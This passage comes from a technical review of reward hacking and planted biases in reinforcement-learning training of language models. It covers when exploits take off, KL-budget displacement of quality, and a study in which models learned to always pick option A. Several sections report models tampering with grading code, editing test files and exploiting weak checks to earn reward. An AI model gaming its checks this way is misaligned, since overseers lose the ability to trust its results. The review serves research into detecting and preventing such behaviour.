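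### Why each run needs its own curve

Suppose the bias rate in each of eight runs jumps from 2% to 90% within a few steps, the first run at step 50 and the others at 50-step intervals up to step 400. Although every run rises suddenly, the average bias rate climbs in a straight line, by 11 percentage points every 50 steps. On a log-odds plot, the average would even seem to slow down at first.

Psychologists have objected to group averages since the 1930s, according to *Slow or sudden*, a review of animal learning. The review notes that these averages obscure how quickly many animals go from naive to expert. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* explains why this happens when people learn a rule: at any moment, the average mixes those who have discovered the rule with those who haven't.

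Averages can also mislead about the direction of change. In one setting where all 64 questions shared an accepted error, Li and colleagues' ten runs started with an error share of about 0.13 and ended with shares between 0.02 and 0.56. The final median was lower than the starting value, at 0.11, but one extreme run raised the mean to 0.16.

Experimenters who want an average as well as the separate curves can first align the curves at their onset steps. They can require the bias rate to stay above 50% for two checkpoints in a row, so that a single noisy checkpoint isn't mistaken for the onset.

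A jump between separately trained models is weaker evidence that uptake accelerates than a jump within one run. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that when training runs tend either to succeed or to fail, the most common result can jump as models grow while the average changes more smoothly.

### Simulating the onset step

The 325 coding runs in *SimHack* also provided the data for a simulator that predicts the onset step t50 before training. The runs used GRPO to train Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems. They covered 33 training recipes, which differed in model size, the selection and order of problems, the number of answers per problem, the learning rate and the KL penalty. The researchers planted a loophole in the grading. A program earned 0.5 points for compiling and 3 more for either passing the real tests or satisfying a much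 weaker check.

The simulator replaces the language model with three probabilities for each problem: that an answer is correct, that it exploits the loophole, and that it does neither. It estimates their starting values from 1,024 answers per problem for one loophole and 256 for the other. It then repeats the following calculation for every training step.

For each scheduled problem, it first draws as many simulated answers as the recipe specifies, then standardizes their rewards within the problem, as GRPO does.

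The simulator then works out how these rewards affect every problem, including those not scheduled for that step. Each pair of a problem and a behaviour has learned numbers that describe how strongly it influences others and how strongly it responds to them. Combining these with the standardized rewards gives a multiplier $m$ and an addition $c$ for each behaviour on each problem. The proposed change is

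$$g = m\,\Delta + c$$

where $\Delta$ is how far training has already shifted the log-odds of that behaviour relative to "neither".

Finally, the simulator smooths $g$ over recent steps to get $\bar g$, scales it according to the learning rate, and adds it to the shift:

$$\Delta_{\text{new}} = \Delta + \rho\,\bar{g}$$

It converts the new log-odds back into probabilities and starts the next step. Suppose a policy begins with 20% correct answers, 2% exploits and 78% neither. Adding 1 to the log-odds of exploits raises their share to 5.3%, and adding 3 raises it to 29%.

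The update rule allows for both steady and accelerating growth. If $m$ is zero and $c$ is constant, the log-odds rise linearly. If $m$ is positive, earlier gains compound. With $m$ and $c$ both at 0.02, no smoothing and $\rho = 1$, the shift after 100 steps is 6.2, compared with 2.0 when $m$ is zero. The researchers judged the simulator by its predictions of onset, so its success doesn't establish which kind of growth occurred.

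For the main test, they fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model and predicted onset for the larger one under eight unseen recipes. They compared the predicted median with the median of five real runs. As a benchmark, they also replaced the simulator's prediction with five other real runs of the same recipe.

| Recipe | Error of the simulator | Error of five other real runs |
|---|---|---|
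| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |
| Random order, first version | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| Random order, second version | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Most exploited problems first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Most exploited problems last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easy problems first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 32 answers per problem | 19.3% | 40.3% |
| 64 answers per problem | 8.5% | 22.3% |
| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

The simulator also ranked the recipes well, with a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and real order, compared with 0.67 for the five real runs. The perfect score for the lower learning rate is probably an artefact. The study records the last step as the onset for any run that never reaches 50%, so if no run at the lower learning rate reached 50%, any prediction of "never" would count as exactly right. Without that recipe, the simulator's average error is 12.9%.

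The benchmark column may be more useful for planted-bias experiments. Medians from two sets of five runs with identical settings typically differed by about a quarter, and by more than 40% for two recipes. With five runs per condition, researchers could easily mistake that variation for an effect of planted strength. Developers may also care more about unusually early onsets than about the median, and for early onsets the simulator was only slightly better than five real runs.

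More answers per problem led to earlier onset, probably because rare exploits appear sooner in larger groups. Starting with easy problems also led to earlier onset than many other orders. The researchers suggest that this leaves the hard problems for later, when few correct answers compete with the exploits. Four problem orders that they designed and chose with the simulator's help delayed onset by an average of 96.6% compared with four ordinary ones.

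Most runs had a KL penalty weight of 0.001, and some had 0.01. The study doesn't compare onset steps between these two groups, and none of the eight test recipes changed the penalty. The results therefore don't show whether a stronger penalty delays onset or only lowers the plateau.

### How much the starting rate predicts

A policy that exploited the loophole more often before training could still take longer to reach 50%. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) found a much closer link between starting rate and onset. The company planted a bias by rewarding a small Llama model for using a particular word. The total reward was a weighted average of the bonus for that word and an ordinary task score.

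In one set of runs, the model wrote stories about an ancient forest, and each run rewarded a different word. The table adds the average rise in log-odds per step. It also shows how long uptake would take under the GRPO growth curve for large groups if only the word affected the reward. The curve is scaled to match the run that rewarded "forgotten".

| Rewarded word | Starting rate | Steps to 50% | Average rise in log-odds per step | Steps predicted by the growth curve |
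|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 0.22 | 11 (by construction) |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 0.23 | 27 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 0.12 | 51 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 0.13 | 63 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 (47.7% at step 100) | 0.06 | 87 (to reach 47.7%) |

These runs give little evidence that a word's growth accelerates as it becomes common. Rarer words took longer and gained log-odds more slowly on average, which is consistent with acceleration, but the growth curve for a constant bonus predicts a similar pattern.

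The three lowest starting rates are very uncertain. All the rates in the table are multiples of 1 in 640, which suggests that the figures for "Tuesday", "copper" and "ocean" are based on one, two and three sightings respectively. A single sighting in 640 answers is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.004% to 0.9%. Each onset also seems to come from a single run.

The two studies are compatible. Prime Intellect changed only the word and kept the model and prompt the same, while the *SimHack* runs also differed in features that affect how quickly a behaviour spreads. Such features affected uptake in another set of Prime Intellect's experiments, in which the model had to satisfy a list of writing rules. The rewarded word "silver" reached 50% at step 38 when the task score required passing every rule, which the model almost never managed. It reached 50% at step 47 when the score counted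 only the easiest rule, which the model always passed, and at step 77 when the score was averaged over seven rules, so that the model could gradually improve.

Prime Intellect attributes this to competition between the two rewards. In GRPO, when every answer in a group gets the same task score, only the word makes their rewards differ. A starting rate is therefore most useful for comparing biases when training is otherwise identical.

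The company also found that the variance of the word reward peaked within two steps of the word's takeoff, and took this as a sign of the underlying mechanism. But the peak follows from arithmetic, because the variance of any yes-or-no feature is $p(1-p)$, which is always highest at $p = 50\%$.

### A retreat before the rise

A constant bonus for a single behaviour should never make that behaviour less common, apart from noise. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, describe a case where an exploit retreated before it took over. They trained two models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on programming problems and left the grading code open to tampering. Both models went through the same three phases in all five of their runs:

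| Steps | What the policy did |
|---|---|
| About 0–10 | Often tried to tamper with the grading, but usually failed to earn the reward |
| About 10–25 | Mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success |
| After about 25 | Tampered again, by a different method that worked |

A curve of attempts would fall and then rise, while a curve of successful exploits would look flat and then rise sharply. Both curves would combine two methods that earn different rewards, so the late rise doesn't show that one behaviour suddenly began to spread faster. For a planted bias, experimenters should check that early and late biased answers have the same form and earn the same bonus.

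Scarce reward for honest work seems to have driven the rebound. When the problems were easier, the stronger model kept solving them and never returned to tampering, but the weaker one did. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct answers per step could influence training. As they lowered the limit from 50 to 10, the retreat from tampering became shorter and tampering took over sooner in both models. This fits Prime Intellect's result that the planted word spread fastest when the model could hardly ever earn the task reward.

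### Signs that come before the behaviour

Training logs alone may not show early signs of uptake. Moya and colleagues proved that a checker's rewards look the same whether the answers it accepts are right or wrong, so detecting uptake early requires another measurement.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model against an incomplete set of tests with three known weaknesses and questioned it directly at each checkpoint. They showed it the same programs each time and asked whether each one solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and what might explain any difference. Two other language models scored the replies from 0 to 5.

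| Sign | Approximate step at which it passed its threshold |
|---|---|
| Telling correct programs from incorrect ones | 27 |
| Recognizing what the tests would accept | 47 |
| Explaining how a program could exploit the gap | 103 |
| Exploiting the tests in at least 25% of answers, at two evaluations in a row | 164 |

The gaps between these steps depend partly on the thresholds, because question scores and exploitation rates are on different scales. A comparison among checkpoints that still looked harmless, where the policy exploited the tests in under 5% of answers, is more convincing. Twenty steps later, the exploitation rate averaged 5% for checkpoints with a low combined score on the three abilities and 37% for those with a high one.

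The same study contains a stronger case of real acceleration. At about step 180, when the exploitation rate was 40%, the researchers switched to a complete set of tests. The rate fell to 3%, but the combined score barely changed. After 80 steps they restored the faulty tests, and the exploitation rate passed 25% again in 22 steps, where it had taken 164 the first time.

Part of that difference comes from the higher starting point, which log-odds can take into account. The log-odds rose by about 0.11 per step during the return from 3% to 25%, but by only about 0.04 per step when the original run went from 25% to 40%. With a constant push, growth should have been slower at the lower rates, so the push toward exploitation had probably become stronger. The figures are approximate, and a change in the learning rate could produce the same pattern.

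It's less clear that questioning a policy would give early warning of a brand bias. A policy has to work out how to exploit a test, but it can learn to name a coffee machine without understanding its grader. The log-probability margin for the brand name is probably a better early sign.

### Loopholes and small bonuses

Most evidence of sudden onset comes from loopholes that give the full reward at once. In *SimHack*, if one answer in a group of 16 exploits the loophole and the others merely compile, its standardized reward is 4.1 above theirs. In the coffee-machine example, the 1-point bonus is worth about 0.5 on the same scale, because rewards also vary with answer quality. A loophole therefore reinforces each rare success about eight times as strongly, and its onset is likely to be earlier and sharper than the bonus's.

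With a small bonus on a graded score, onset can be too gradual to assign to a single step. Wang and colleagues calculated onset under 12 combinations of thresholds. For five of their six successful plants, the earliest and latest estimates were 4 to 46 steps apart. For the sixth, the rigid answer format, they ranged from step 301 to step 443. When asked to produce that format, the policy succeeded in only 66% of trials, compared with at least 95% for the other features, so difficulty may have slowed its spread. Reporting the steps at which a bias rate passes 25%, 50% and 75% would show a gradual rise that can't be seen from t50 alone.

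## Checking whether the bias displaces the intended reward

A policy that can move only a limited distance from the reference policy has to split that movement between the planted bias and everything else that raises the reward. If much of the movement goes to the bias, answers improve less than they would have without it. Quality can still rise throughout such a run, so a rising gold reward doesn't rule out displacement.

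### Two features sharing one KL budget

Let quality $q$ and the bias $v$ be independent across the reference policy's answers, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The bias here is a matter of degree, such as how much an answer flatters the user. The reward gives quality a weight of 1 and the bias a weight of $b$:

$$r = q + b\,v$$

The best policy under a KL penalty raises average quality by $1/\beta$ and the average bias by $b/\beta$. The KL divergence is half the sum of the squared shifts, so a KL budget of $K$ nats allows a total shift of $\sqrt{2K}$, divided in proportion to the weights:

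$$\Delta q = \frac{\sqrt{2K}}{\sqrt{1+b^2}}, \qquad \Delta v = \frac{b\,\sqrt{2K}}{\sqrt{1+b^2}}$$

With a budget of 8 nats, the total shift is 4 standard deviations:

| Weight of the bias | Rise in quality | Rise in the bias | Quality gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 3.98 | 0.40 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 3.58 | 1.79 | 11% |
| 1 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 29% |

Independent features split the KL budget in a fixed ratio, whatever its size. A weak bias reduces quality very little, because the loss grows with the square of the bias's weight. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) cites an experiment in which average reward rose roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, as this model predicts, but that result doesn't test the predicted split between features.

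A yes-or-no bias such as the coffee-machine brand uses less of the KL budget because the KL divergence it can add is capped. If the brand starts at 10% and its planted strength is 0.5, the best policy at 8 nats still raises quality by 3.90. Even at full uptake, quality would rise by 3.38.

GRPO divides its optimization pressure between the features in the same ratio. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) calculates the correlation between each part of a summed reward and the standardized reward that GRPO trains on. For independent parts, this correlation is the part's standard deviation divided by the total's. With $b = 0.5$, it is 0.89 for quality and 0.45 for the bias. The paper proposes standardizing each part separately before adding them. That would ruin a planted-bias experiment, because a bonus of any size would then count as much as quality.

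### When quality runs out of room

Suppose that quality can rise by at most 3 standard deviations, perhaps because the policy already answers most questions as well as it can. The bias has a weight of 0.5 and no such limit:

| KL, in nats | Quality without the bias | Quality with the bias | Rise in the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.79 | 0.89 |
| 4.5 | 3.00 | 2.68 | 1.34 |
| 8 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.65 |
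| 12.5 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

The biased run catches up in quality at about 5.6 nats. After that, all movement goes into the bias, which grows about three times as fast per unit of $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as before. Experimenters who compared quality only at 8 nats would therefore miss the earlier loss from displacement.

Quality may also fall once training reaches a limit. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) represents the achievable policies as a solid with flat faces. Training moves through the solid in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest. When training reaches a face, it has to continue along that face, and the new direction may no longer raise the true reward. A length limit on answers could have this effect, since at the limit each added sentence of flattery would replace a useful one.

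### When quality and the bias are correlated

For normally distributed features with a correlation of $\rho$, a closed form in *Reward Bias Substitution* leads to

$$\Delta q = \sqrt{2K}\,\frac{1+b\rho}{\sqrt{1+b^2+2b\rho}}, \qquad \Delta v = \sqrt{2K}\,\frac{b+\rho}{\sqrt{1+b^2+2b\rho}}$$

At 8 nats, quality rises by 4.00 in every control run, but the bias moves too:

| Correlation | Bias in the control run | Quality and bias, $b = 0.5$ | Quality and bias, $b = 1$ |
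|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −2.00 | 3.46 and 0 | 2.00 and 2.00 |
| 0 | 0 | 3.58 and 1.79 | 2.83 and 2.83 |
| 0.5 | +2.00 | 3.78 and 3.02 | 3.46 and 3.46 |

A positive correlation between the bias and quality reduces the loss of quality, which is how the policy that Hahm and colleagues engineered could win more comparisons as its bias rate rose. A negative correlation can hide the bias. With a correlation of −0.5 and a bias weight of 0.5, the bias ends where it started, so uptake is zero, although the control run would have reduced the bias by 2 standard deviations. Preventing that reduction lowers the quality gain by 0.54 standard deviations. At this correlation, quality falls below its starting level only if the weight exceeds 2.

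*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) derives the effect without assuming normal distributions. A spurious feature reweights answers at each quality level by a factor that depends on how the feature varies at that level. In the paper's simple example, training lowers the share of acceptable answers even though the reward looked predictive beforehand.

Ichihara and colleagues trained models to translate English into Japanese, rewarding both accuracy and readability, with no planted bias. Under GRPO, a Llama model's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example it had stopped writing Japanese altogether. Accuracy also fell slightly in the two other models tested. The rewards probably conflicted, since both scores would have risen if the two features were independent. When they standardized each reward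 separately, accuracy ended at or slightly above its starting level in all three models.

The budget model fails when a reward model makes occasional enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that, if such errors are common enough, some policies can get arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence. For example, if a reward model overrates one strange answer by 10,000 points, and the policy raises that answer's probability from one in a billion to one in a thousand, the average reward rises by 10 points while the KL divergence rises by only about 0.013 nats. A bias inside a trained reward model might cause this failure, although a fixed bonus can't.

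### Comparing quality at equal KL and at equal steps

To test for displacement, experimenters should train several policies with the planted bias and several without it, then compare their quality at equal KL and, separately, at equal numbers of training steps. The quality score should come from a judge that wasn't used in the training reward and doesn't share the bias.

| Biased run's quality at equal steps | At equal KL | Likely explanation |
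|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | No measurable displacement |
| Lower | Same | The biased run has moved less far |
| Same | Lower | The biased run needs more KL for the same quality |
| Lower | Lower | The bias takes up part of the movement or harms answers directly |

Comparing finished runs with the same penalty weight can hide displacement. In the independent model, quality rises by $1/\beta$ whether or not there is a bias. With $\beta = 0.25$ and $b = 0.5$, the biased and unbiased runs both gain 4.00 in quality, but the biased run uses 10 nats instead of 8.

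The size of the loss helps distinguish budget-sharing from direct harm. Moving the brand rate from 2% to 30% uses 0.58 nats, which should cut the quality gain at 8 nats by about 4%. A 20% loss would suggest that the bias was also making answers worse. A 4% loss would be hard to detect. If the quality gains of identical runs have a standard deviation of 10% of the average gain, experimenters would need about 100 runs of each kind. A stronger bonus is therefore more practical for this test.

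Displacement can be almost total when each answer can earn the reward by solving the task or by cheating, but not both. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) asked policies to combine given numbers to reach a target, but also let them edit the file that tested their answers, so the loophole was in the test rather than in a reward model. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which happened to cheat. After GRPO, the policy cheated in 96% of its answers, which leaves at most 4% correct. When the researchers removed the cheating examples and repeated the training, cheating stayed near zero and about 78% of answers were correct.

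Some models in that study started cheating after their true reward levelled off, while others abandoned correct solutions they had been producing. Stopping the exploit didn't always restore quality. A strict instruction not to modify the tests suppressed cheating but reduced the share of correct answers to zero.

### A length penalty that made answers overconfident

Discouraging one feature can also push a policy toward another. *Reward Bias Substitution* tested this by subtracting a length penalty from the score of an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the resulting score for 600 GRPO steps, with penalties of 0, 4 and 8 points per 100 tokens and four seeds at each level.

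| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open-ended questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

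The penalty shortened answers, but the most heavily penalized policies also got many more open-ended questions wrong while expressing slightly more confidence. A developer who checked only answer length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed this harm. In the run without a penalty, open-ended accuracy and confidence stayed near their starting levels, so training alone doesn't explain the changes.

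The 95% interval for the accuracy loss at the strongest penalty runs from 29% to 52%, and the evidence for a loss at the weaker penalty is borderline. The researchers evaluated every policy at step 600, so the results don't show how the policies' accuracy would compare at equal KL.

Hedges such as "I'm not certain, but" take up space, so a policy can shorten its answers by dropping them. In the Gaussian model, this correlation between shorter answers and fewer hedges is enough to make answers more confident, even if the reward model doesn't reward confidence. The researchers think the reward model also treats confidence as a sign of quality, but they did not test this directly. It's less clear why accuracy fell.

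### Why a fixed set of answers can't reveal the change

Developers often check a correction to a reward model by rescoring a stored set of answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that this can't show what the correction will do to a policy. The proof constructs four reference policies and keeps the reward, the correction and the stored answers the same for all four. Every score on the stored answers is therefore identical, even if the checker knows each answer's true quality. After training, the four policies end in four different ways:

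| Change in true quality | Other biases stay the same | Another bias changes |
|---|---|---|
| Improves | Successful correction | Improvement with a side effect |
| Worsens | Overcorrection | Bias substitution |

The result depends on how features correlate in the policy's own answers. For example, a length penalty makes a policy more confident if its short answers are more confident than its long ones, but doesn't change its confidence if both are equally cautious. A stored set of answers from elsewhere doesn't show which is the case for a given policy.

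A published method for removing length bias failed in this way. It estimates how reward changes with length overall and subtracts that trend from the reward model's scores. Across five reward models, this cut the average absolute correlation between reward and length on a stored set from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n compares only answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average absolute correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. For one reward model, best-of-n accuracy on school maths problems fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

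Sampling from the trained policies solves the problem if experimenters measure true quality and several biases besides the targeted one. If they tracked only quality and the targeted bias, they could not tell the two columns of the table above apart. The researchers recommend measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy. They found, for example, that model answers were about 125 characters shorter when they sided with a user whom others had judged to be at fault than when they did not. A length penalty might therefore encourage sycophancy, although it had no clear effect on sycophancy in their GRPO runs. Measuring more biases still cannot rule out substitution by a bias that was not measured.

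For the coffee-machine experiment, this means scoring answers from both the biased and control policies for length, confidence and sycophancy as well as brand mentions. A quality loss that seems to come from the brand might come from one of the other three instead.

### Training with the correct option always at A

A policy may keep an ability but stop using it. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, studied this by planting a pattern in the training questions instead of a bias in the reward model. They turned school maths problems into four-option questions and always put the correct option at A. The reward model scored every answer correctly, but a policy could earn the reward by always choosing A, without doing any maths. Control runs used the same questions with the options shuffled.

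The researchers trained ten models with GRPO, using up to three seeds for each, and tested them on 135 new questions with shuffled options. After biased training, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time and got 26% right, which is about chance. Its control runs chose A 33% of the time and got 67% right. For Llama 3.1 8B, biased training raised how often it chose A from 26% to 94% and cut accuracy from 82% to 31%. The larger Qwen2.5 models stayed accurate and chose A at low rates.

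The preference for A developed during training. Susceptible models shifted toward A rapidly, but the checkpoint at which their option-A rate first reached 75% varied widely between models. The timing and final strength of the shift also varied between seeds. The training schedule may have encouraged the shortcut, because in the first stage the models were asked for a letter with no reasoning.

Once every answer in a GRPO group chooses A, all of them earn the same reward for correctness, and that reward no longer affects the policy. Training then neither improves nor directly penalizes the model's ability to do maths, so the model could keep that ability without using it.

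### Lost ability or overridden ability

Mishra and colleagues looked for answers in which the reasoning was correct but the chosen option was wrong. In one, Qwen2.5-3B worked out that one juice box cost $2 more than another (option D) but then chose A. The researchers counted such cases both with a strict check, which compared the last number in the reasoning with the correct answer, and with GPT-4.1-mini, which judged whether the reasoning supported the right solution.

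| Model | Control, judge | Biased, judge | Biased, strict check | After 200 clean steps, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 22% | 17% | 5% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 11% | 43% | 29% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 6% | 66% | 19% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4% | 10% | 4% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 14% | 11% | 3% | 9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9% | 22% | 6% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2% | 29% | 16% | 11% |
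| Gemma 3 1B | 31% | 27% | 10% | 29% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4% | 9% | 1% | 8% |

These figures give a rough estimate of how much ability survived. When a policy nearly always chooses A and the options are shuffled, the questions it gets wrong are close to a random sample. Biased Qwen2.5-1.5B got 74% of questions wrong. Its reasoning was correct on 39% of those by the strict check and 58% by the judge, compared with 67% accuracy in the control runs. Most of its maths ability therefore seems to have survived, even though it nearly always chose A regardless of its reasoning. For Llama 3.1 8B, the same calculation gives 23% to 42%, compared with 82% accuracy without the biased training, so that model probably lost much more of its ability.

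The gap between the two checks is a serious limitation, especially for Qwen2.5-3B. A low rate of contradiction can also have different causes. The 14B model rarely contradicted its reasoning because it usually chose correctly, whereas a weak model may have had little correct reasoning to contradict.

The shortcut spread to questions unrelated to maths. On 50 MMLU questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A about 77% of the time after biased training and 27% after control training. The researchers also asked it to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. It chose killing in 84% of 50 samples when that was option A and never when it was option B, so the cause was the option's position rather than a new preference for violence. These results show that the shortcut can spread, but they don't establish how widely, because one test used only 50 questions and the other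 used a single prompt.

Another 200 GRPO steps with shuffled options repaired some models better than others. Qwen2.5-3B almost stopped contradicting its own reasoning. On MMLU, two Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of the questions, and two Llama 3.2 3B runs did so on more than 70%. Qwen2.5-1.5B also still chose the harmful option A in 70% of samples. Experimenters should check for the bias outside the training subject even after accuracy recovers.

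Quick recovery suggests the policy had kept the ability, but it could also mean the skill is easy to relearn. Training the reference policy for the same 200 clean steps would show how much a model can learn in that time. A similar test for the length-penalty experiment would be to remove the penalty, train briefly, and check whether accuracy on open-ended questions returns.

For a brand bias, experimenters can remove the brand mentions from the biased policy's answers and score the rest. If the edited answers are as good as the control policy's, the biased policy has added brand mentions without losing ability. If they are still worse, the bias has displaced some of the improvement that training would otherwise have produced.

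## Repeating the measurement across reward-model and policy sizes

A larger reward model could increase a planted bias's influence by learning the planted rule more exactly from a few hundred examples. It could also reduce that influence by judging quality better and so relying less on a crude cue such as a brand name. Both effects can occur in the same model, and the planting method determines which an experiment can detect.

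### Fixed bonuses and learned biases

A 1-point bonus added to the score is the same for every reward model. Its planted strength depends on the spread of the other scores, but rescaling the rewards removes any difference between models. In the ideal model, where quality and the bias are independent, uptake against $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ should then be the same at every size. A fixed bonus therefore can't show whether larger models learn biases better, only whether a more accurate quality score changes uptake, for example because it correlates differently with the bias.

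A reward model has to learn a planted bias from preference data, so the strength of the bias can vary with the model's size. Baumgärtner and colleagues planted a preference for naming an entity in a particular tone and compared two reward models, Flan-T5 XL and the smaller Flan-T5 Large (330 million parameters). On one dataset, the smaller model was almost as good as the larger one at preferring positive mentions, but much worse when the planted tone was negative or when an answer named the entity in the wrong tone. On the other dataset, it matched the larger model when the tone was right but was again worse at rejecting the wrong tone.

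The smaller model seems to have learned something closer to "reward the name". This supports the idea that larger models learn a planted rule more exactly, though two sizes are too few to show a trend. The scoring rule therefore matters, because a policy trained against the smaller model could show as much uptake as one trained against the larger model if experimenters counted every mention, but less if they counted only mentions in the planted tone.

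### Reward models from 3 million to 3 billion parameters

Gao and colleagues varied reward-model size while holding the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons. For best-of-n, both coefficients of their gold-reward formula changed smoothly with size. For reinforcement learning, they could use the same $\alpha$ for every size, and only $\beta$, which controls the eventual decline, fell as the reward model grew.

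For example, with invented coefficients of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the gold reward peaks at 1.8, at 20 nats. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.3 raises the peak to 3.1 and moves it to 106 nats. At 1 nat, however, $\log d$ is zero and the formula gives the same gold reward for both values of $\beta$, so an experiment that stopped there would find no effect of size.

Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, whatever their size. Above that threshold, larger models generally improved faster, but they didn't need substantially less data to reach it. The researchers note that this last result contradicts some of OpenAI's other internal findings. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave the same gold reward as one pass, while one pass over 8,000 gave a substantially higher reward.

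That threshold of 2,000 examples applies to learning a broad sense of quality from scratch. A planted bias can take fewer. Zhang and colleagues planted a strong preference for bold text by mixing at most about 500 pairs into a much larger dataset.

The fall in $\beta$ suggests that larger reward models have fewer accidental biases, but it doesn't show that they resist biases planted in their labels. The proxies' only errors were failures to match the gold model's labels, and larger proxies made fewer of them. If the labels themselves favour a brand, a proxy that matches them more closely also learns the brand preference more closely. Gao and colleagues say their setup doesn't capture mismatches between the labels and what people actually want, and biased preference data creates such a mismatch.

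### A law for comparisons and KL budget

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how the coefficients depend on the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues propose one for the gain itself. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, the best achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

Either the number of comparisons or the KL budget sets the limit, whichever is smaller, and increasing the other can't help.

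In the proof, each possible answer has a gold reward $R$ drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. The reference policy chooses among relevant answers independently of their rewards, so its average reward is $\mu$. Let $\Delta$ be the trained policy's gain over that average.

The KL limit follows from a standard inequality, which bounds how far an average can rise when a distribution moves by $K$ nats. For any positive number $t$,

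$$t\,\Delta \;\le\; K + \log \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{t(R-\mu)}\big] \;\le\; K + \tfrac{1}{2}t^2\sigma^2$$

Dividing by $t$ and choosing $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, which makes the bound as tight as possible, gives $\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The data limit comes from counting. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of about $2pM$ answers, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws is limited by the square root of their logarithm. Together, the two limits give

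$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Aouad and colleagues construct a policy that achieves this bound up to a constant factor. They use the comparisons on every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers, which reveals the full ranking. For each prompt, the policy draws about $e^K$ of the relevant answers at random and picks the highest-ranked. This is a form of best-of-n and uses at most $K$ nats. The same scaling holds with noisy labels, although the constant then depends on the noise.

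Under the resulting rule, the KL budget grows in line with $\log(pM)$, so ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats. Nobody can observe $p$ directly, so developers can use the rule to adjust a budget but not to choose the first one. A developer whose gold reward peaked at 8 nats with 30,000 comparisons might try about 10.3 nats with 300,000.

For the experiment, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts. The researchers trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons, adding prompts as the dataset grew. They then found each proxy's peak gold reward on 128 new prompts. This table shows how much of the variation in the peak four formulas explained for the smallest proxy, with noiseless labels and best-of-n:

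| Formula for the growth in peak gold reward | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| $\sqrt{\log M}$ | 99.2% |
| $\log M$ | 99.0% |
| $\sqrt{M}$ | 80.3% |
| $M$ | 57.1% |

The data clearly rule out the last two formulas, but they can't distinguish between the first two for this proxy. With noisy labels, $\log M$ fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. For the larger proxies with noiseless labels, the predicted form fitted significantly better than all three alternatives. The gold rewards within a prompt weren't exactly normal, so the pattern seems to hold under some violation of the theory's assumptions.

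These fits test how the peak depends on the amount of data, not the rule for the KL budget. They also come from best-of-n and reweighted samples, and PPO needs more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, so a budget tuned on best-of-n would probably be too tight for PPO.

### Does more data from a biased source help?

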